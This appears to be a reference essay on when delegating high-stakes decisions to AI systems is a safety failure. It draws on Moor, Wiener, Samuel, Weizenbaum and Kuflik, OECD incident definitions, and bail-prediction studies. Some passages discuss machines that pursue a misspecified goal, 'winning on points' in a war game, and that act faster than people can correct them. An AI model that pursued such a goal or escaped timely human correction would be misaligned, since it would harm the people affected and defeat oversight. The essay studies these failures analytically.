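# Delegating high-stakes decisions to AI systems: when it is a safety failure

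## What delegating a decision to a machine means

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving the system the power to settle it. Sometimes an institution does this openly, as when a bank lets software refuse loans. Often there is no written rule, and a person keeps accepting the system's recommendations until they are, in practice, the decisions. People now delegate in both ways in medicine, lending, public administration and office work, and some of the decisions are serious.

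AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Delegated decisions can be awkward cases for the field because a bad outcome follows from both a machine's answer and a person's readiness to act on it. Suppose a government sets its tariffs by a formula, a chatbot asked for a tariff formula gives much the same one, and stock markets fall, roughly as happened with the United States' tariffs in April 2025. One observer calls this a failure of AI, while another calls it bad economic policy and sees no reason to mention the chatbot. They may agree on every fact and still disagree because they mean different things by a decision, the power to make one, and a harm that AI has caused.

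### Deciding, and having the power to decide

It is reasonable to doubt that a machine decides anything. The philosopher Moor (1979) responded to this doubt in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action by any method. Someone told to pick any card makes a decision by picking one, and people can use a coin to make decisions in the same sense. In the broad sense, it means investigating the possible actions, evaluating them, and choosing one based on that evaluation.

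The sceptic accepts that computers can do the first but not the second. Moor's counterexample was a program by A. L. Samuel that played checkers. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of its features, and used the scores to choose a move. It adjusted the weights with experience until it beat a champion. A human player could choose moves in the same way, but more slowly. Moor also didn't think that making decisions required consciousness, since drivers in heavy traffic make many complex decisions while thinking about something else.

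Moor's other distinction, between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them, is more useful here. He argued that people confuse the two when they object that computers never decide because humans merely use them to decide. Having the power means being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which voters conferred. The country uses its president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. People can confer power on a computer too, and Moor thought they should be clear about what they then give away: "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

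Delegating a decision means transferring the power to make it, whether or not the recipient has the ability to work it out. Two people who agree to abide by a coin toss give the coin that power, even though it has no ability at all. A system can also have the ability without the power, as when a chatbot may be able to work out a tariff schedule but cannot impose one.

People can also say they delegated a decision when they did not. In Moor's example, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. Managers chose the size of the cut and the rule for making it. So it helps to ask which part of a decision the system made before blaming or excusing the system.

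When people delegate to each other, they usually hand over more than power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines good delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass along with the work and both parties know their roles. Delegation by habit includes little of this. The system gains authority, but nobody has written down what it may decide or who answers for the result.

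### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The number of levels depends on the purpose, and four are enough to show who settles a decision. These roughly match the four levels of autonomy on the reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

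| Degree | What the system does | What a person has to do | Nearest OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts, scores or forecasts | Form a judgement and act on it | Human support |
| Recommends | Proposes a course of action | Approve it before anything happens | Human in the loop |
| Decides unless stopped | Acts by default | Notice the error and step in | Human on the loop |
| Decides alone | Acts | Nothing | Human out of the loop |

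The second and third degrees depend on human review, in which a person checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the same progression through five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs consent. An observer can read an activity log and shut the agent off in an emergency.

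A decision may be delegated to a different degree in practice than on paper. Imagine a bank whose software recommends approving or refusing each loan, while a loan officer has the final say. Over a year, the software recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applications and approving the rest, and the officer signs off on every recommendation after a few seconds. Every applicant would get the same answer if the bank removed the officer and applied the recommendations automatically, but some answers would change if it moved the software's cut-off. In practice the software makes the decisions, although nobody at the bank chose to delegate them.

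A perfect record of agreement with the software does not by itself prove that an officer has delegated the decision. An officer who read every file with care and found the software right 1,000 times would leave the same record as one who approved every recommendation without checking. The two would differ in how they handled a wrong recommendation, and a year without a visible error does not show what either would do.

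The first officer's behavior is usually called over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the typical definition as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision to a system when it is inappropriate to do so. Under the second part of this definition, the officer can over-rely on the software before it has made a mistake. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system does not flag, instead of checking.

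A low degree of formal autonomy is therefore a weak safeguard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, places its warning about over-reliance at Level 1, near the bottom of a scale of autonomy. For higher levels, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They worry about AI agents that pass instructions down a chain in this way, and the loan officer, though human, does the same.

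### What makes the stakes high

A decision is high-stakes when an error in it would be large, hard to reverse, or hard for the people affected to contest.

Size is the obvious part, and it has several dimensions. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an earlier OECD paper, Perset and Aranda (2024) list, among others, the severity of a harm, who or what suffers it, how far it spreads geographically and whether it recurs. They also allow that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. For example, one wrongly refused loan may matter little outside one household, but a faulty rule that refuses ten thousand could cause serious harm.

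Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Irreversibility matters only when something of value is at risk, since most mistaken emails cannot be unsent but are trivial. The same decision can also have both reversible and irreversible effects. A government can withdraw a tariff within a week, but an investor who sold during the resulting fall in the market does not get the shares back at the old price.

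Contestability is easier to overlook. If a bank refuses an applicant without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, an error that the bank could fix in a minute may never be fixed. The applicant must also be able to tell that the decision was wrong, which is related to what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking an outcome. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

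### Accident, misuse and structure

AI policy has a standard set of classes for the causes of harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that the field used two, accident and misuse, and argued for a third.

- Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Their prototype is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.
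- Misuse risk is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, as with faked video for political disruption.
- Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and institutions around the technology. AI may change the situation in which people compete, or existing pressures may lead people to build and use AI dangerously.

They objected that the first two cover only the last step in a causal chain, either a person misusing the system or the system misbehaving. They drew a comparison with the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped to bring about the war and to widen it.

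Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer something close to a test, which is whether a change in one person would have reduced the danger. On the misuse view, the danger would have been smaller if one malicious person had lacked the motive or had less access. On the accident view, it would have been smaller if one engineer had been more patient or careful. On the structural view, changing any single agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

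Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash simply an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that better engineers might have helped, but that the pressure would have remained.

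The classes overlap, as people who use them admit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on the 2019 article, concedes that structural risks overlap with the other two classes, and that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Negligence is particularly hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Over-reliance is often negligence of this kind, so calling its result an accident doesn't settle whether anyone is at fault.

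### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broader than any of these classes. As Perset and Aranda state it, an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a fall in the markets could qualify if the use of an AI system led to it. A chatbot's agreement with officials after the fact does not meet any part of the definition if they never consulted it.

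Perset and Aranda extend the word "use" to "intentional or unintentional misuse", so a misuser in the OECD's sense may simply be careless, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a misuser as someone who acts unethically.

Perset and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect links between an AI system and an incident. The system is directly involved when it is the primary reason for the harm, contributes to it, or fails to act on something it should have handled. It is indirectly involved when the harm comes from over-reliance, intentional misuse, human error by developers, operators or users, or a failure to comply with the law. In several of the indirect cases the system may work as intended, so an AI incident, as they use the term, need not involve any failure of the AI.

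European law uses the same pair of words. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and draft guidance on this duty appeared in September 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft makes an AI output reportable even if it contributes to harm through a human decision, as long as people used the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way. One of the draft's examples is a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

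Perset and colleagues illustrate over-reliance with a similar case, in which a physician accepts the wrong treatment suggested by an AI diagnostic tool. They class the tool's link to the incident as indirect, but the same table lists erroneous output as a sign of direct involvement. User error also fits if the physician lacked training. Perset and colleagues expect such overlaps and ask whoever reports an incident to select every link that applies.

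The case is also hard to classify as accident, misuse or structural risk. The tool's designers did not intend it to recommend a harmful treatment, so the harm looks like an accident. If the maker's instructions required an independent diagnosis and the physician skipped it, the harm comes from unintentional misuse in the OECD's sense, though this would hardly count as misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. If the hospital also bought the tool to halve the time for each patient, and managers criticize physicians who fall behind because they stop to check, the cause looks structural. Neither a more accurate tool nor a reprimand for this physician would give the next physician time to check.

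## The arguments over machine decisions, 1948 to the 1990s

The dispute over whether to blame a machine or the people who rely on it is about as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a theory of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic, wrote about the book in the French newspaper *Le Monde* and asked whether such machines might one day govern. According to *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010), hardly any true computers existed at the time.

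### The governing machine

Dubarle described machines that collect data, work through a set problem and, if necessary, carry out the solution. His article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, then applies this idea to politics. A machine could gather figures on production and markets, then calculate the most likely course of events from the average psychology of the population and the measures open to a government. Anti-aircraft predictors, which estimated where a pilot would fly next, already showed that a machine could handle probabilities about human behaviour. The possibility of chess machines showed that a machine could also find the most favourable decision, within limits. If politics is a game in the mathematical sense, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player and the only one coordinating everybody's decisions. It could leave every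 other player a choice between ruin and cooperation with the plan, without needing violence.

Dubarle did not expect this soon. The rules of politics change during play, partly because the players react to the results so far, and he pointed to the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American presidential election. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people were unaware of what skilled players were doing to them, or agreed to leave the decisions to a privileged few. He feared both a machine that worked and what a government would have to do to its citizens to make it work.

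Wiener quoted most of this in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised) and added his own account of the danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, but he worried that one group of people would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, or that leaders might govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, even though no single machine made policy, because planners were mechanically applying the theory of games.

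That last point matters for any attempt to blame AI for a decision, because a government that sets tariffs by a crude formula fits Wiener's description whether or not a chatbot supplied the formula.

Dubarle himself soon backed away. Triclot reports that Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. This reply addressed timing but left open whether people should want the machine if someone could build it.

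### Criticism that comes too late

By 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he made two arguments that people often conflate, one about time and one about purpose.

Wiener used the argument about time against the common view that people can always step in and change what machines do because they made them. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he saw no reason why they should understand it in time. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and human criticism then comes too late to be useful.

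He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves work but the body no longer reports its own position. The patient can move and still cannot stand up. Similarly, a person may have a perfectly good off switch and no information that would tell them to use it. The argument amounts to a condition on human control:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

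An off switch shortens only the third term. Wiener's example of the bottle factory shows why the others matter. Someone programs the factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens without superhuman speed, because information about sales reaches the owner too slowly. The argument therefore applies to fast machines and also to slow institutions, such as a benefits office that learns of its errors only when appeals come back a year later.

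A program that learns takes longer to understand. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could outplay the people who had programmed them. Such a program adjusts its own policy, so its designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. The designer can recover that understanding by studying the program, but this takes time, which is short under the condition above.

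### Winning on points

The argument about purpose concerns what people tell the machine to achieve. Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who has won. If those rules differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

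In AI safety terms, this is a specification error, in which the system follows a faulty goal that people gave it. Wiener illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire.

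The two arguments support each other, but either can hold alone. A wrong criterion can do harm slowly if nobody looks at the results, and a machine with the right criterion can still contain an ordinary fault that nobody finds in time. More time for review helps people find such faults, but it helps with a wrong criterion only if the reviewers judge by what they want and not by the score. A general who checks the machine's plan against the rules of the war game will find that it wins, even if it would not achieve what he wants.

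### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist whose checkers program Moor later used as his example of a machine that decides, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in, according to the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. The full sentence includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

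Samuel's reply works against the idea that a computer will develop wishes of its own out of nowhere, but it is much weaker against Wiener's two arguments. The disagreement depends on what "put in" means. For Samuel, a programmer has put a move into the machine if it follows from the programmer's rules. Wiener cared about whether the programmer could foresee the move early enough to object. A move can follow from the rules even if the programmer could not foresee it in time. Samuel wrote the rules by which his program learned, but he did not know what weights it would end up with.

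The reply concedes Wiener's case about purpose. If a machine can act only on what people put in, then it will also act on a mistaken rule for victory and on all the subsidiary intentions that follow from that rule. Wiener's machine can therefore lose a country while winning a war game just by following instructions, without any will of its own.

Samuel (1962) kept to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and writing of perplexing problems that people ought, in all justice, to delegate to machines. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on an essay that Wiener had written in 1952, before Wiener's warnings grew darker. He described Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. He also pointed out that Wiener had thought computers unsuited to storing and processing information,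 which became their main use.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed little about fault, since both thought the failings were human. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. In one draft of his comments Samuel called that conclusion still valid, and in another he objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener worried about computers because the failings were human, while Samuel thought people should stop worrying about computers for the same reason.

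### Laziness and the wish to avoid blame

In a 1964 interview for U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener was asked whether computers might get the upper hand. He answered that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people were so impressed by the word "machine" that they no longer asked what they could and could not leave to it. If they let a machine outsmart them, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. He guessed, with no survey behind the figure, that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and that in many others they were using the machine to get intelligence that was not there.

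Wiener returned to nuclear war, where he thought nobody was an expert because nobody had experience of it. People wanted systems that would tell them when to push the button, but he wanted systems that would show what happened if they pushed it under many different circumstances and, above all, tell them when not to. He was asking for a machine that would inform people and have a veto at most, not one that would recommend or decide. Researchers have since tried something close to the arrangement he feared, using language models in simulated crises.

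In the interview Wiener said he did not mind whether people called the unwillingness to decide laziness or cowardice. The two are worth distinguishing, and his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) helps to do so. It describes a motive that Wiener admitted was hard to prove in any particular case, the desire to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it elsewhere. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat, and an army gives a firing squad some blank cartridges so that no soldier knows who fired a fatal shot. A machine serves the same purpose especially well because its user cannot fully understand it and can presume it is objective.

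Someone who accepts a machine's answer out of laziness may well check it if checking becomes quick and easy. Someone who accepts it to avoid blame gains nothing from an easier check, because checking would make the decision theirs again. Improving the machine doesn't help either, since a better record makes it a better excuse. Over-reliance can look the same from outside in both cases, and an organisation that mistakes blame avoidance for laziness will buy better software and see no change.

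Samuel's reply does not answer this argument, which does not depend on anything the machine does. The argument's weakness is that "laziness" suggests a fault of character, while people may defer to a machine for other reasons. A clerk with four minutes for each case may be unable to check the machine's answer. A physician may reasonably believe that a system will give a better answer than she would, and usually be right. Wiener offered no way to tell reasonable trust from laziness before something goes wrong.

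### Refusing a correct answer

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should never be given to a computer, however well it performed them. He came to this view after writing one of the first conversational programs, which imitated a psychotherapist. The earlier objections were to machines that make mistakes, or to people who stop noticing those mistakes.

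In the passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that they may sometimes make correct ones. He argued that they should not be given these tasks because they will reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers were outsiders to human affairs, as a person can be an outsider to another culture, but more completely. He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

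Moor replied that Weizenbaum confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may be an outsider to a community and still make better medical decisions than anybody in it, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at treating infections. Moor also argued that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it can give, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. He thought that a computer might never support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but that nobody could rule this out in advance.

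This is a good reply to the comparison with outsiders, but it does not quite answer the main claim. Moor defends the computer's competence, and Weizenbaum had already conceded that a computer could reach correct answers, at least in some cases. For Weizenbaum to be right, something other than accuracy must matter in a judge. Perhaps a defendant is owed a hearing from someone who knows what it would be like to go to prison, or who must face the person they sentence. Those are real considerations, and some people would accept a few more wrong verdicts for them. But they need an argument, and in this passage Weizenbaum mostly expresses disgust that anyone should ask for one. They also apply to fewer decisions than he wanted, since few people would refuse the right antibiotic because the system that chose it had never been ill.

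### How to tell whether a computer is competent

Moor wanted to replace verdicts about all computers with evidence about particular ones. The evidence he asked for depends on the standards that a decision has to meet. When the standards are clear, as with a bet on a horse, one can classify each decision as correct or incorrect and judge competence from the record. A bettor's record of wins and losses matters much more than whether he can give good reasons for his bets. Psychologists had been comparing statistical predictions with those of experts in this way since the 1950s.

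Under fuzzy standards, people will often disagree about whether a decision was correct, as they do about a professor's grades. This makes a clear record hard to establish, so the justifications for decisions matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor does not report how often the same experts would have accepted a colleague's recommendations, a comparison needed to judge whether 75 per cent is good or bad.

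He allowed a third kind of evidence, from inspecting the program itself. This was useful in practice because a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs, though it was not essential in principle, since people trust each other's judgement without looking inside each other's heads.

From this he drew two questions for anyone relying on a computer: what is it competent at, and how has anyone demonstrated that? "The computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested it. These questions make Wiener's charge of laziness easier to apply. People are at fault when they rely on a system without being able to answer them, whatever their motives, and even if the system turns out to be right.

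Both tests have gaps where the stakes are highest. A track record requires many decisions with known results, and nobody can collect one for launching missiles. Wiener's remark that there are no experts in atomic war applies to machines too. A simulation could replace the record, but someone would have to define what counts as success in it, and the argument about winning on points would apply again.

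Judging MYCIN by its justifications worked because the same rules produced both its advice and its explanations. A physician who found a bad rule in an explanation had found a real fault in the decision. If a system composes its justifications separately from the process that produced its answer, a reader may be judging only how well it writes them.

### Where Moor drew the line

Moor then asked whether there were decisions that computers should never make even if they were competent. He considered three maxims and rejected them all.

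One maxim is that computers should not make any decision that humans want to make. It would be absurd to have a computer choose which shoe to put on first, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, those lives would matter more than the pleasure of deciding. Another maxim is that computers should not make any decision that humans make more competently. Moor objected that some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality.

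The third maxim, that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, is the one most people would now defend. Moor imagined computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause. If accidents also rose sharply whenever passengers took over, there would be a strong moral case for not letting them do so.

Moor's example differs from nuclear war in ways that explain the apparent conflict with Wiener, who feared machines that nobody could stop in time. Each error does limited harm, and errors are frequent enough to leave a record. Passengers lose the power to override individual decisions, but a government can still withdraw the cars if the record turns bad. Withdrawing a system afterwards helps little when one error can do most of the damage, as in a war.

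Moor accepted only one limit on computer decisions. He argued that because people want computers to work for human ends, they should never let computers choose basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples were human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge other decisions by these values, and by definition have no more basic values by which to judge a decision to change them. He thought this limit would restrict computers very little, because humans rarely revise their basic values.

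The weak point is the phrase "priorities among them", because ordinary decisions set priorities all the time. A hospital, for example, might be able to afford only one of two programmes. Programme A would save ten patients who would each live two more years, and programme B would save four who would each live ten more.

| | Lives saved | Years for each patient | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
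| Programme B | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Both serve the value of human life, but a hospital will choose A if it counts lives and B if it counts years. Any system that recommends one of them must contain an answer to whether lives or years should count. If the hospital's board chose that answer openly, the computer has stayed within Moor's limit. If the system learned it from past decisions, a computer has set a priority between basic values, possibly without anyone noticing.

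Everyone agreed that the weights in Samuel's checkers program were for winning games, so a lost game showed that they were bad, but the hospital will never see a result showing that it should have counted years. Moor's limit therefore either forbids much more than he thought or permits computers to settle questions of value as long as each one is small. The limit can be rescued by requiring people to set such weights themselves and write them down. That rule is reasonable, but following it takes work, and it is not the minor restriction that Moor described.

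### Handing over authority and keeping watch

Moor ended by arguing that computers cause the results of their decisions but are not legally or morally responsible for them, since "one cannot sue a computer". People therefore have a duty to keep asking what the computer is competent at and why it is better to use one. He expected economic pressure to undermine that duty.

In *Computers in Control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik used the duty to distinguish rationally transferring authority from irresponsibly abdicating autonomy. He argued that a person can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up background oversight. To transfer authority without abdicating, in his view, they must stay ready to review, at least from time to time, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised it to do, and to take the authority back if it is not.

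On this view, nobody has to check each decision. The bank whose loan officer signs everything might still be acting responsibly if someone else regularly tested the software on cases with known answers and could switch it off. The bank is abdicating its responsibility if it treats the officer's signature as the oversight.

Wiener's argument about time shows a limit to Kuflik's rule. A yearly review is adequate only if a year of undetected errors would be tolerable. Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise an error. Kuflik warned that if people rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience that went into the programs, the computers will magnify human fallibility instead of correcting it.

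Kuflik also gave a milder version of Weizenbaum's claim, that some things are not worth having somebody else do, even somebody better at them. A person who lets a computer choose a present for a friend may give a better present but miss the point of giving one, and a person who lets a computer solve a crossword misses the point of doing it. These examples are more persuasive than Weizenbaum's because the value plainly lies in doing the thing oneself. Sentencing a defendant is less clearly like this, since most of what matters there is what happens to the defendant.

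### The maxim about accountability

A much shorter argument has become better known than any of these: a computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a management decision. It appears on a typed page usually described as part of a 1979 IBM training presentation. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote up its history in 2025, traced the image of the page to a 2017 social media post. The original reportedly turned up among someone's father's work papers and was later lost in a flood, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy. The page may well be genuine, but it is weak evidence of what IBM believed in 1979.

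The maxim's conclusion does not follow from its premise alone. Moor accepts the premise and still allows computers to make a wide range of decisions, because he holds the people who delegate accountable. The conclusion also requires that only the decision maker can answer for a decision, which is false in ordinary management. A director answers for what her staff decide, and if two managers settled a contract by tossing a coin, nobody would excuse them on the ground that a coin cannot be held accountable.

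A better version of the missing step is that, for some decisions, it may not be enough for someone to answer for the choice to delegate, because the people affected are entitled to an answer about their own case. A manager who can only say that the software usually performs well has not told a dismissed employee why she lost her job. With this step added, the argument supports a narrower rule that, where people have a right to reasons, someone must be able to give them and to change the outcome. The rule would exclude some uses of computers in management but allow most.

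The maxim also does not prevent what it seems to forbid. A company can follow its wording by giving a manager the loan officer's role, which makes her accountable for decisions she may not have had the time or knowledge to make.

### Where the arguments put the fault

Hardly anyone in this dispute blamed the machine for wanting something bad. The argument about time comes closest to blaming the machine, because its speed and learning help make it impossible to correct. In demanding evidence, Moor also allowed that a computer might simply be incompetent. Most of the other arguments are about the people who set the goal, used the answer or stopped watching.

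| Argument | Where the fault lies | If the machine's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The governing machine (Dubarle, Wiener) | The state or group that uses it for control | Still holds, and accuracy makes it worse |
| Criticism comes too late (Wiener) | The gap between the machine's pace and people's understanding | No harm this time, but nobody could have known |
| Winning on points (Wiener) | The people who chose the criterion | Holds if "right" only means a high score |
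| Laziness and avoiding blame (Wiener) | Users | Still holds, since the habit remains |
| Unacceptable bases (Weizenbaum) | The people who assign the task to a computer | Still holds, if something besides accuracy matters |
| Untested competence (Moor) | A poor machine, or users who never tested it | Still holds against the users |
| Choosing basic values (Moor) | The people who let a computer choose them | Still holds, as there is no agreed right answer |
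| Abdication of oversight (Kuflik) | Users | Still holds |
| Accountability (the IBM maxim) | The organisation that delegates | Holds where people are owed reasons |

The table omits Samuel because he was denying a danger. On his view, the programmer would still be at fault for a bad decision unless the machine had malfunctioned.

A more accurate machine would therefore answer only some of these arguments. It would reduce the harm done when criticism comes too late, because there would be fewer errors to criticise, and it would pass Moor's test of competence once someone had run that test. It would not correct a badly chosen goal, and would pursue that goal more effectively. People would also have a better reason to stop checking its decisions, and those who wanted to avoid blame could more easily shift it to the machine.

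## When handing over a decision is rational

A system that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the person it replaces. In that case, leaving the decision to the person also does harm, although that harm goes unreported. Any judgement about delegation therefore needs a human baseline, which psychologists began measuring long before chatbots existed.

### Clinicians against equations

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or statistics make better predictions about people. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he made this a central question in applied psychology and defended it as a real question against many objections.

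Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical method as human judgement that relies on informal thought and sometimes discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method is a formal procedure, such as an equation. Both methods can start from the same information, such as test results, a life history and an interviewer's ratings. They are compared on how well they combine that information, so an equation can outperform human judgement even when it uses ratings that only a person could have supplied.

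*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' judgement with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A hospital can't infer from this average which method is better at its own task, but it also can't assume that its experts are better just because they are experts.

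The main objection is that a person can notice something the equation omits. In the standard example, an equation predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he is in hospital with a broken leg. The objection is sound if people can tell facts like the broken leg from details that only look important. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, notes that a judge may respond to informative facts missing from the data, perhaps a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, but may also respond to noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between courts.

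### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a model on this decision, using cases from New York City, where it depends heavily on how likely the defendant is to return to court.

The researchers trained a model on past cases, using only information that judges had at the hearing and leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. The model consists of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. In simulations where the model chose whom to jail, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for the outcomes they studied, including failure to appear in court. The simulated gains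 were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

These results are hard to verify because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers can't observe which defendants were jailed needlessly. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this partly by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can take the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the model jail the riskiest of them until it matches a strict judge's jailing rate. They can then compare the model's outcomes with the strict judge's.

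Another difficulty is that judges may want something other than what the model predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular. The researchers checked this and found reductions in every category of crime. But the simulation also reduced the decision to release or detention, leaving out whether to set bail and how much to ask for, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance.

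The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* restates this as algorithms being 20% more accurate, but the share of judges who make mistakes doesn't measure how well an algorithm would do in their place. Rambachan stressed that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be better, and that the answer depends on what the justice system is for.

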